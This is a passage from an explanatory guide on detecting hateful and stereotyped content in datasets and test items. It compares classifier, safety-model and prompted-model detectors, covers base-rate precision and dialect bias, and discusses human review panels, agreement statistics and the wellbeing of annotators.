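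A developer can test whether an agent finds faults in a dataset by planting some in a copy. For example, the developer could delete half of one group's records, reverse a tenth of another group's labels, and see whether the agent reports both changes. Li and colleagues made artificial datasets with known amounts of bias to calibrate their scripts, but they tested the agents only on the five real datasets.

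## Finding hateful and stereotyped text in large text datasets

C4, the web text collection in the earlier example about pronouns, has 365 million documents. Reading each for one minute would take a person about 3,000 working years, so a developer who wants to find the hateful or stereotyped ones has to rely on detectors. Four kinds are in common use:

- A word list flags any document that contains a listed word, whatever the context.
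- A toxicity classifier is a fairly small model that developers have trained on labelled comments. The best known is Perspective API, from Google's sister company Jigsaw.
- A safety model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a language model that its developer has trained to spot harmful requests to chatbots and harmful replies.
- A prompted model is a general-purpose language model that follows written rules, as in the screening of test questions.

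*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) compared the last three kinds on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI published, 31% of them toxic. "Toxic" here covers sexual content, violence and self-harm as well as hate.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 82% | 55% |
| Llama Guard 3, with examples | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, prompted with rules | 72% | 91% |

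The prompted model did best overall, but its success depended on which model was used with the prompt. The researchers had refined the prompt's wording on GPT-4o. On a separate set of 491 web pages, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages with this prompt, Gemini 2 Flash found 55% and Gemma 2 27B found 23%. A developer who switches models therefore has to test the prompt again.

### A benchmark of hate and stereotypes

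Stereotypes are often politely worded, so a detector that finds abuse may miss them. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested detectors on both. The study combined 46,781 English texts from twelve existing datasets of hate speech, stereotypes, and sentences that link men or women to particular jobs. Detectors had to identify whether each text was biased and which of nine demographic axes it targeted: gender, sexual orientation, disability, age, race, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status or physical appearance.

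About half the texts were used for training and as examples for the prompted models. The detectors were tested on the rest, excluding any that closely resembled a training text. The table shows some of the results for the simpler question of whether a text is biased at all.

| Detector | F1 | False positive rate | Biased texts missed | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 0.938 | 22.5% | 4.7% | 102 ms |
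| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned | 0.920 | 32.8% | 5.0% | 13 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 0.834 | 52.7% | 15.3% | 545 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ten examples | 0.888 | 55.7% | 4.6% | 591 ms |
| GLM-4 9B, ten examples | 0.870 | 77.5% | 2.3% | 385 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, ten examples | 0.752 | 18.6% | 35.9% | 371 ms |

The four prompted general-purpose models wrongly flagged about half to three quarters of the unbiased texts. Their F1 scores don't reflect this because about 70% of the texts in the benchmark are biased. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.82, barely below that of Llama 3.1 70B without examples. Adding the ten most similar training texts to the prompt greatly reduced misses but didn't reduce false alarms.

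Some of those false alarms are debatable. Majumdar and colleagues turned the question-answering benchmark BBQ into a detection test by joining each description to an answer. They counted the text as unbiased if the answer reversed a stereotype. One such text describes a Mormon and an atheist and ends "The Atheist man had multiple wives." The prompt told models to accept text that contradicts a stereotype, but a reader could reasonably object to this one.

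The benchmark may also overstate how well the fine-tuned models perform, because they were trained on the same twelve datasets that supplied the test texts. Three of these datasets contain only biased texts and provide more than a quarter of the biased texts in the benchmark. A classifier could do well on them by learning to recognise their style. DeBERTa's F1 was above 0.97 on all three, but between 0.77 and 0.85 on StereoSet, ToxiGen and RedditBias, which mix biased and unbiased texts. Nobody has shown that it would do as well on ordinary web pages. The fairness classifiers for test questions did much worse on item types missing from their training data.

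Llama Guard missed most of the stereotypes. Every text in this version of CrowS-Pairs is biased, so its F1 of 0.50 means it caught about a third of them. Its F1 was 0.36 on StereoSet and 0.17 on BBQ, and it found almost none of the sentences that tied a gender to a job. Yet it scored 0.90 on HateXplain, a collection of hateful and offensive posts, and slightly higher than DeBERTa on ToxiGen, a set of AI-written statements about minorities. These results make sense for a model that Meta built to moderate chatbot conversations, but Llama Guard is a poor choice for finding stereotypes in a dataset.

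All the prompted models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model might well raise fewer false alarms, but speed would still matter. At the speeds in the table, checking as many texts as C4 has documents would take about 14 months on one graphics processor with DeBERTa, and almost seven years with Llama 3.1 70B.

### Gaps between groups

A detector with a good overall score can still do poorly on particular groups. DeBERTa's miss rate was 21 percentage points higher on the worst of the nine axes than on the best. The fine-tuned models generally did worst on nationality.

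About 12% of the biased texts target more than one axis, and DeBERTa missed these much more often. Its miss rate was up to 28 percentage points higher for texts that target both gender and sexual orientation than for texts that target only one of the two. For gender and race, the gap was up to 31 points. Llama 3.1 70B with ten examples had smaller gaps, of 16 points for gender and sexual orientation and 9 points for gender and race.

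These gaps are large for a detector that misses only 4.7% of biased texts, probably because they also include texts that the detector flagged without naming the right groups. For example, a hateful joke about Black women might be flagged only for gender. That may not matter to a developer who just wants to find biased texts, but one who used the labels to count attacks on Black women would undercount them.

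Majumdar and colleagues reduced the gaps by giving rarer axes and unbiased texts more weight in training. The gap for gender and race fell from 56 points to 31, while the false positive rate rose slightly, from 20.3% to 22.5%. They did not check individual groups within an axis, so equal results for race as a whole could hide worse results for Asian people, for example.

### When biased text is rare

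In most real datasets, far fewer than 70% of the texts are biased. Suppose a developer runs the fine-tuned DeBERTa on one million texts, 1% of them biased, and the model's error rates stay the same.

| | Biased | Unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,530 | 222,750 | 232,280 |
| Not flagged | 470 | 767,250 | 767,720 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 232,280 flagged texts, 9,530 are biased, a precision of about 4%. The same error rates give a precision of about 91% on the benchmark because biased texts are far more common there.

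The other detectors would not solve the problem, because at the rates in the earlier table, precision would be about 3% for Llama Guard and 2% for Llama 3.1 70B with examples. DeBERTa's false positive rate would have to fall from 22.5% to about 1% for half of its flags to be right. The 470 biased texts DeBERTa missed would also be hard to find among the 767,720 unflagged texts, and the developer could only estimate their number by reading a sample.

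Even a base rate of 1% may be too high. Mendu and colleagues used a prompt to have GPT-4o classify three million pages from C4 and two other web collections, and it labelled only 0.2 to 0.3% of them as promoting hate or violence. At 0.3%, DeBERTa's precision would be little more than 1%. Milder stereotypes would raise the total, but Mendu and colleagues didn't count them separately.

However, the false positive rate would probably be lower on random web pages. The unbiased texts in the benchmark are mostly about social groups and are easy to mistake for biased ones, whereas a random page may be a recipe or a shoe advertisement. On the 491 test pages, which the researchers had chosen to include many on sensitive subjects, the GPT-4o prompt wrongly labelled about 2% of the non-hateful pages as hateful. On the three million ordinary pages, it applied that label, rightly or wrongly, to at most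 0.3%, so its false positive rate there can't have been much higher than that. The figure of 222,750 false alarms is therefore more realistic for a million forum comments about religion or immigration than for a million random pages.

Even so, pages that discuss hate are hard for any detector to classify. In the same three collections, neutral discussion of hate and violence, such as news reports and history lessons, was six to twelve times as common as text promoting them. Mendu and colleagues attribute many of the prompt's mistakes in this category to news reports that quote hateful statements.

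In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 240,000 random tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each one. They found that 0.7% were hateful on average. They then tested Perspective API, publicly available classifiers and two small language models.

The detectors' average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall, had a mean of 87.2% on a set of short test sentences, 40% on existing research datasets, and only 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of the drop occurs because hateful texts are a smaller share of random tweets, and a detector that scored texts at random would have an average precision close to that share. But the detectors also mistakenly gave high scores to insults and swearing that attacked nobody as a member of a group. These made up about a third of the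 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample of 20,000.

Moderators using the best detectors would have had to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. Reading 1% would have caught 20 to 40% of them in most of the languages and countries. These figures are rough because hateful tweets were rare, and the Kenyan sample had only 31. Platforms may also have better private detectors.

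### How detectors learn to penalise identity terms and dialect

False alarms affect some groups more than others. Two early cases show how a detector can come to flag harmless text by or about a minority.

According to Google, the Jigsaw team found that its Perspective API model did well on test data, and also audited the human labels for accuracy. Users then discovered that the model gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments containing identity terms. In a second audit, the team found that most training comments with terms for race, religion or gender were correctly labeled "toxic", because people had mostly used such words online to attack someone.

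The fault was in the selection of comments. If 60 of every 100 training comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 10 of every 100 other comments, then the word is good evidence of toxicity within that dataset. A classifier will learn to use it and give a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". Comparing label rates for comments with and without each term can reveal this fault, while checking labels one at a time can't. The remedy is to add harmless comments that contain the terms.

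The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that Sap and colleagues (2019) found skewed labels in widely used hate-speech datasets, which linked features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in that dialect or by people who identified themselves as African American. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. Annotators' beliefs also affect such labels.

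Correcting the labels seems to work better than correcting the model. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on 86,000 tweets and tried several ways to weaken its reliance on particular words. One method reduced false positives on tweets with swear words from 65% to 44%, but it also lowered overall accuracy from 94% to 90% and raised false positives on tweets with inoffensive identity terms from 10% to 14%. Training on only the third of the tweets that were hardest for the model cut false positives on tweets with these identity terms to 6% with no loss of accuracy, but dialect bias remained.

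Zhou and colleagues then tried changing the labels. They had GPT-3 translate toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into the English more typical of White Americans. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. A model trained on the new labels showed less dialect bias. The researchers call this a proof of concept, since a machine translation can lose the meaning that made a tweet offensive.

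### Whether the problem persists

Later tests show that it does, though not in every detector. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than five million queries. The table gives results for four of the services on two datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The abuse in Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments, is mostly open, while the hate in ToxiGen is mostly implicit.

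| Service | False positives, Civil Comments | Missed, Civil Comments | False positives, ToxiGen | Missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |

Perspective API rarely flagged harmless text but missed three quarters of the implicit hate. Google's other service flagged more than half of the harmless comments. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, it marked 385 as toxic, although only 200 were. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. The services also tended to flag slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, and replies that condemned hate speech.

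*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on transcripts of 1,954 English and Spanish speech clips. A word list had a high false positive rate, which rose when a clip mentioned a social group. Detoxify, a neural classifier, had a low false positive rate, which fell when a clip mentioned a group. Its training data included Civil Comments, a dataset labelled with the groups each comment mentions.

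The evidence on dialect is less encouraging. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high, on average, as text in standard American English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the language, toxicity and quality filters it examined were more likely to keep text in mainstream White English than in African American English. In one of the twelve training collections it examined, only 0.007% of documents were in African American English.

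None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. A developer can check any detector by taking harmless sentences, changing only the group or the dialect, and comparing the scores.

### What deletion costs

If the developer in the DeBERTa example deleted every flagged text, the dataset would lose 23% of its texts to remove less than 1% that were biased. C4 is a real example of such losses.

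The makers of C4 started with a copy of the web from April 2019 and removed every document that contained any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed the dataset without this filter to see what it had removed.

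The filter had removed about 30 million documents, which made up 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by subject. Only 16 groups, with 31% of those documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a small sample of the removed documents and judged 22% of those containing "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage.

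The researchers also used software to estimate each document's dialect. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They did not check how many of the removed documents were harmless, so these are not false positive rates. The dialect software was also trained on tweets and may be less reliable on web pages. African American English was rare even before filtering, at roughly 0.1% of documents without the filter and 0.07% with it.

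C4's word list didn't make hateful text rarer. Mendu and colleagues found sexual content on 0.5% of C4 pages and 2.2% of unfiltered web pages, but hateful or violent content on 0.3% of C4 pages and 0.2% of unfiltered ones. C4's other filters removed many harmless pages, such as shopping sites, which may explain why the share of hateful text was no lower.

Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to filter web text. They argue that a model trained on the remaining text will work less well for the people whose writing the filter removed, though they didn't train one to test this.

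### Alternatives to deletion

Deletion is especially damaging when the text is hard to replace. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) worked with Common Corpus, a collection of out-of-copyright books and newspapers, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. Existing filters performed poorly on this material. In one set of old newspapers, the word "bitch" always referred to a female dog or another animal. A classifier trained on web text gave high toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "army".

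The researchers therefore built their own classifier, Celadon, in three steps:

1. They wrote a scale from 0 to 3 for each of five categories: bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, plus violence. A 0 means that a text mentions a stereotype only objectively, if at all, and a 3 means that it openly promotes hatred or violence.
2. They had the language model Llama 3.1 score two million passages in nine languages, and published the results as a dataset called ToxicCommons.
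3. They trained Celadon, a small DeBERTa model, on about 640,000 of those passages. It scored 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, compared with 205 minutes for Llama.

They then added up the five scores and chose a treatment.

| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no category at 3 | Keep the text unchanged |
| 3 from a single category, or 4 to 6 | Add a content warning |
| 7 or more | Have Llama rewrite the text |

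A content warning explains, in the passage's original language, why the passage may be harmful, so that a model is trained on the objection together with the text. Llama isn't given the categories Celadon flagged and can reply that the passage is harmless, which provides a second check for the classifier's false alarms. For the worst passages, Llama removes the hateful content and tries to keep the style and subject. Google used a related method for its 2023 language model PaLM 2, tagging part of the training data by toxicity with Perspective API.

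Basing the treatment on the total score produces some odd results. A passage that calls for violence against a racial group could score 3 for race and 3 for violence, a total of 6, and would get only a warning. A passage that scores 2 in each of four categories would total 8, and Llama would rewrite it. A developer who cares most about extreme hatred could instead base the treatment on the highest single score.

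The evidence for Celadon is also thin. Its accuracy for disability bias was 98.5%, but almost 98% of the training passages had a score of 0 in that category. Adjusted for how common each score was, its accuracy ranged from 70% to 75% across the five categories. These figures measure agreement with Llama's scores, which the researchers had compared with human scores on only about 15 passages. They did not train a model on the treated text, so it is unknown whether warnings and rewriting make a model less biased than deletion would.

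Rewriting a newspaper article from 1880, unlike adding a warning to it, also removes evidence of what people printed and believed at the time. A model trained only on the cleaned version would learn a false history. A developer who rewrites such texts should at least mark them as altered and keep the originals.

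## What human reviewers catch and where they disagree

Detectors learn from human judgements, so they also learn people's mistakes. How well reviewers judge depends partly on who they are, and also on their training and the order in which they work.

### How to run a review

Buros Center for Testing's *CCC Standards* (2017), training material for a committee that advises California's community colleges on tests, includes an invented example of a sound review. All 17 panelists work with students who are learning English, and none wrote the items. At least two panelists come from each ethnic group that makes up more than 2% of the colleges' students. They take an online course beforehand, and on the day of the review they go through the written guidelines together until everyone understands them.

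The panel works in blocks of ten items. Each panelist first rates every item alone, as having no problem, a problem the writers can fix, or a problem that requires removal. The panel then discusses the block. Panelists can change their ratings afterwards, but the organisers also keep the original ones.

Panelists rate each item alone before discussing it because a confident speaker can sway the rest. If 16 of 17 panelists pass an item when rating alone and all 17 flag it after the discussion, one person probably noticed something the others had missed. Someone who saw only the final ratings would think the fault was obvious.

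A team should also ask reviewers for a written reason with each flag, naming the codebook entry and the people affected. The reason should be specific enough for an editor to see the barrier and how to fix it, as in "Pupils in city flats may not know what a yard sale is" rather than "Unfair to some pupils."

It helps to ask about different faults separately, as Hambleton and Rodgers do with fairness, bias and stereotyping in *Item Bias Review*. They count an item as biased only if it causes differential item functioning (DIF), so a question about a woman who cooks while her husband fixes the car could contain a stereotype without being biased.

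### How accurate reviewers are

Trained reviewers can judge items accurately when they know what to look for. Engelhard et al. (1999), in *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees*, trained 39 members of a working review committee and gave them 75 items whose flaws the researchers already knew. The items covered eight kinds of cultural flaw, such as favouring one sex, and eight kinds of technical flaw, such as a factual error. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 94%, and reviewers were better at finding cultural flaws than technical ones.

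As with detectors, high accuracy can mean little. If each item had exactly one of 16 possible flaws and reviewers answered yes or no for each flaw, a reviewer who always answered no would be right on 94% of answers.

Ordinary practice seems to be less careful. Golubovich, Grand and colleagues (2014) found in *An Examination of Common Sensitivity Review Practices in Test Development* that reviewers don't always receive training or adequate guidance, and that most of the insensitive content they encounter is subtle. Expert reviewers agreed only modestly on how insensitive particular items were. Subtle content and poor guidance could both lower agreement, but better training would fix only the poor guidance.

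Some of the same researchers had already tested two common assumptions about these reviews, that the reviewer's background matters a great deal and that insensitive items harm test takers' performance. For the first study in Grand, Golubovich and colleagues (2013), *The detection and influence of problematic item content in ability tests*, students acted as reviewers and looked for insensitive items. The researchers used signal detection analysis, which separates how well a reviewer can tell insensitive items from acceptable ones from how readily the reviewer flags anything. The usual measure of the first is:

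d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose one reviewer flags 80% of the insensitive items and 30% of the acceptable ones, while another flags 50% and 9%. Their d′ values are almost the same, at 1.37 and 1.34. The first reviewer catches more insensitive items only because they flag more readily, which a team could correct with a clearer rule about when to flag. A reviewer with a low d′ needs more training or reassignment to other work.

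The students differed in both respects, but only slightly. Demographic characteristics predicted review quality less well than the other individual differences that Grand and colleagues measured. Choosing reviewers by sex or ethnicity alone may therefore add little accuracy, although professional reviewers might differ from students. ETS still recommends making the pool of writers and reviewers as diverse as possible. One reason to do so is that a varied panel is more likely to include someone who recognises a particular insult or doesn't know what a yard sale is.

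In the second study, the researchers expected insensitive items to show DIF between men and women and to provoke negative reactions. They found neither.

This result concerns sex, so it doesn't rule out effects on ethnic or religious groups. The study could also have missed a small effect, and an item that distracts men and women equally would show no DIF between them. The result covers insensitive content, not items that require knowledge some test takers lack, such as the length of a kilometre. It still weakens the argument that test makers must remove offensive material because upset test takers will score lower.

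### Whether respect is reason enough

A test maker could still remove a demeaning item out of respect for the people who have to read it. This was roughly the position of the 1999 edition of the joint professional standards. Under the relevant standard, quoted by DRC, a testing company that has worked for the state of Alaska, developers were supposed to try to eliminate content that members of a group generally regard as offensive, unless it was necessary to represent the subject. They did not need evidence that the content changed scores.

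The argument is strong for tests because pupils can't choose to stop reading. Suppose an arithmetic question describes an old man as too stupid to count his change. Rewriting it takes a few minutes and loses nothing, and few people would want to wait for a DIF study first.

Respect sets no obvious limit on what reviewers may remove, because almost any topic could offend somebody. By contrast, a test maker can measure a drop in scores. Respect can also be a reason to include a painful subject. Smarter Balanced tells writers to avoid dangerous or painful experiments on people. In *It Ain't Near 'Bout Fair*, Randall objects that this would exclude the Tuskegee study, in which American government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. She would allow the study in secondary-school science or social studies exams and caution writers only against gratuitous use.

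Respect therefore seems enough reason to change how an item portrays people, especially when a substitute is easy to find. It is a weaker reason to ban a whole topic, because leaving out people's history may also be disrespectful to them. Either way, the reviewer should record respect as the reason and not claim that the change made the scores more accurate.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two reviewers who pass nearly every prompt will agree most of the time, even if they never flag the same one. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance.

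| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A passes | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The two reviewers agree on 180 of the 200 prompts, so observed agreement is 90%. Each flags 10% of the prompts and passes 90%. If they did so at random, both would flag 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the prompts and both would pass 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so they would agree on 82% by chance.

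kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The reviewers therefore achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Of the 30 prompts that at least one reviewer flagged, they agreed on only ten. The chance-corrected estimate is also imprecise because it is based on 200 prompts, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.24 to 0.65.

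Kappa depends on how common flags are. If both reviewers had flagged 90 prompts, both had passed 90, and each alone had flagged 10, agreement would again be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. A team should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because two people with the same blind spot will miss the same problems and still agree.

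For a scale such as accept, edit and remove, weighted kappa treats a split between neighbouring options as less serious than one between accept and remove. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) likewise treats errors between neighbouring categories as generally less harmful.

### Identity, beliefs and offensive text

People's backgrounds affect how they judge offensive text, but usually less than the text does. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts for AI systems from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' characteristics explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis also allowed for combinations of characteristics.

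People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Race had no clear effect by itself, but it changed how much weight people gave to harm to children. Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts, so people might disagree less about an ordinary set. They also asked about harm in general, which is broader than bias.

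Annotators' beliefs can matter more than their demographic categories. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed more than 205,000 ratings of hateful, toxic or offensive text from four datasets. Unlike most earlier researchers, they accounted for how strict each annotator was and how bad each text was. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own.

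Combinations of factors did affect ratings. In one dataset, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In another, older strong conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older strong liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. An average over all older people would hide both patterns. In a third dataset, people who cared most about protecting the vulnerable rated text differently from others, and women may have given higher ratings to texts with slurs about prostitution.

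Few of these patterns carried over from one dataset to another. When Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators of one dataset into two groups, only about half of the effects appeared in both. They also found an apparent effect of being Hindu that seemed to come from the texts the Hindu annotators had received. Designing a review panel around any single result of this kind would be unwise.

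Annotators' beliefs can also lead them to rate some text as more toxic and other text as less toxic. Maurer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than others did, but text in African American English as more toxic.

Members of the same group also disagree with one another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which some members of a targeted group use among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. They recruited 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities through networks for AI researchers. Six to nine people judged 100 texts for each of three slurs.

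The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two raters and missing answers. The highest value for any question was 0.33, for whether one slur was derogatory. Values for whether a moderation system should report a text as hate speech ranged from −0.06 to 0.25, depending on the slur and on whether annotators were asked to assume that the writer belonged to the group. One annotator took a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

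Chance and colleagues conclude that disagreement is an essential part of how communities interpret these words. That is probably true, but other causes may have contributed to the disagreement. The annotators had no training, the texts came without the surrounding conversation, and some questions used categories that people found hard to tell apart. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, a few different answers can also bring alpha close to zero, much as rare flags lower kappa. Even so, a panel with two members from each group should not treat those two members' opinions as the group's.

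### When disagreement is an error

Some disagreement between reviewers comes from mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates labels that people assign for invalid reasons, such as carelessness or a misread instruction, from those that differ because the text is ambiguous or the judgement is subjective. It cites an analysis of two datasets of people's comparisons of AI answers, where more than 30% of the examples had some disagreement and less than a quarter of those cases were pure error. The share of errors may be higher in a fairness review with a detailed codebook, because more of the questions have a right answer.

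Written reasons help a team tell why reviewers disagree. Under the earlier example codebook entry on illness, a diagnosis that takes up more than two sentences needs an edit. If one reviewer counts two sentences and another counts three, somebody has miscounted, and they can settle it by recounting. If they disagree about whether a story concerns falling ill or living with an illness, the codebook is unclear and the team should rewrite the entry. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly recommends improving the instructions when disagreement comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines, but recording and analysing the disagreement when it comes from people's beliefs and experience.

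One reviewer may also know something the others don't. In the Iraqi prompt set, one of the two reviewers pointed out that "of no known tribal affiliation" carries a stigma. On a panel of five where only one person knew this, a majority vote would pass the phrase by four to one. One well-founded objection should outweigh any number of passes from reviewers who were unaware of the problem.

A majority vote can hide which people disagreed. Suppose three women and seven men label a comment about women, and all the women call it hateful while all the men call it acceptable. The majority label is "acceptable", as it would be if any three reviewers had ticked the wrong box. A developer who keeps the individual labels can see that the split follows sex and ask more women to read similar comments, as Maurer and colleagues suggest for slurs against women. A single comment cannot establish such a pattern,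 because the split could easily arise by chance.

Keeping individual labels also lets a developer decide later whether to combine them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical check on whether a set of labels fits better with one shared truth or with consistent differences in how people interpret the items. Averaging makes sense in the first case. In the second, a developer might train a model to predict the spread of opinion, or the opinion of a particular group. A test maker has less freedom, because someone has to accept, edit or remove each item however much reviewers disagree.

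### Fatigue, cost and harm

Tired reviewers make more random mistakes, and they may not notice. A team can check for this by mixing a few earlier items back in and seeing whether each reviewer gives the same answer. Short blocks with a discussion after each, as in the Buros example, break up the reading.

Careful human review is expensive. Chance and colleagues gave each of their 21 annotators a $45 gift card, so labeling 300 texts cost $945. At that rate, a million comments would cost more than $3 million, though asking one yes-or-no question would cost less than asking their seven questions. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that some research groups can't collect many labels for every text, and suggest spending the money on texts that people are likely to disagree about.

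Reading hateful text for long periods can also harm the reader. Most of the evidence concerns content moderators, who see violent images and videos as well as text, so the risk may be lower for people who only read. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators at international contractors and a smaller American sample. By standard questionnaires, about 26% of moderators in each sample probably had post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42% to 49% probably had depression. In clinical interviews, American moderators were about eight times as likely as data labellers and technical support staff to have a current mood disorder. That ratio is very uncertain because the American study had only 45 people in total.

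Moderators who thought their workplace took wellness seriously had fewer symptoms of depression, but people who are already depressed may judge their workplace more harshly.

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one company, 77% of whom had seen hate speech at work. Those who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale of psychological distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less than monthly scored about the same as the weekly or monthly group. This suggests that days off from such material may help, although people who are already distressed may find more of what they see distressing.

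In the same survey, moderators who used counselling and similar services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their distress and wellbeing were not significantly better. Those who worried about confidentiality did worse on all three measures. Employers who offer counselling should therefore make sure that managers can't find out who uses it.

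*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) recommends that research teams explain the risks before work starts, check in often, and limit how much harmful text each person reads. Teams can mask the worst words for people who only need to test software, but masking them for annotators may make the text impossible to judge. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) also recommends giving people a clear way to opt out and spreading difficult material across the team.

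Limits on annotators' exposure to harmful content slow the work. *STEMTOX* (2025), a project on toxic memes, gave annotators no more than 50 examples a day and held a daily 15-minute wellbeing session. With the same cap, ten people would need 60 working days to label 10,000 comments three times each. Because annotators can opt out, projects also have to recruit more people than the job requires. Of the 54 people who applied to join the study of reclaimed slurs, 21 finished the labelling.

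Online crowdworkers usually have less protection than employees. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that they often get little or no warning of disturbing content and are less likely to have access to an HR department or mental health support. A developer who hires them can at least describe the material before they accept the task, and pay them for the work done if they stop early.

Choosing the best-informed reviewers can conflict with protecting them. The people who understand a slur best are often its targets, and a team that sends them every text containing it also exposes them to most of the abuse. The team could ask them mainly about coded or reclaimed language, where their knowledge matters most, and have other reviewers label the open threats and insults.

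## Dividing the work between detectors and reviewers

Detectors are cheap but miss a lot, and careful reviewers are expensive. A team that uses both has to decide which material people read and when they see the detector's flags. Four arrangements are possible:

- People read only the flagged material.
- People read everything, with the flags shown.
- People judge everything first and see the flags afterwards.
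- People read all the flagged material and a random sample of the rest.

### The four arrangements on 1,000 prompts

Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts, 50 of which have a fairness problem, and a detector with 27% recall and 81% specificity, the rates Maeda and Lu reported for their test-item detector. It flags about 14 of the 50 faulty prompts and 180 of the 950 acceptable ones, or 194 in total. About 36 of the 806 unflagged prompts are faulty.

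The table assumes that a reviewer needs two minutes to read a prompt and one minute to reconsider it after seeing a flag.

| People read | Prompts | Hours | Faulty prompts read | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only flagged prompts | 194 | 6.5 | 14 | Nobody sees what the detector missed |
| Everything, flags shown | 1,000 | 33 | 50 | Reviewers follow the detector |
| Everything, flags shown afterwards | 1,000 | 37 | 50 | Reviewers dismiss correct flags |
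| Flagged prompts and 100 others | 294 | 10 | 18 | Most of the missed problems stay unread |

Reading only the flagged prompts takes the least reviewer time, and it may be the only option for a dataset the size of C4. But this detector improves little on random selection. If the team picked 194 prompts at random, about 10 would be faulty, and the 194 flagged prompts include only four more.

Reviewers also overlook some of the faults they read. If they recognise 60% of them, and their misses are unrelated to the detector's, the shares of all problems found are:

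flagged only = 0.27 × 0.60 = 16%

judging everything first = 1 − (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.60) = 71%

The second figure assumes that reviewers accept every correct flag. Since they would find 60% without a detector, the flags add at most 11 percentage points, and reviewers have to reject about 180 false alarms for that gain. The real gain would probably be smaller, because subtle faults are hard for both people and software to find.

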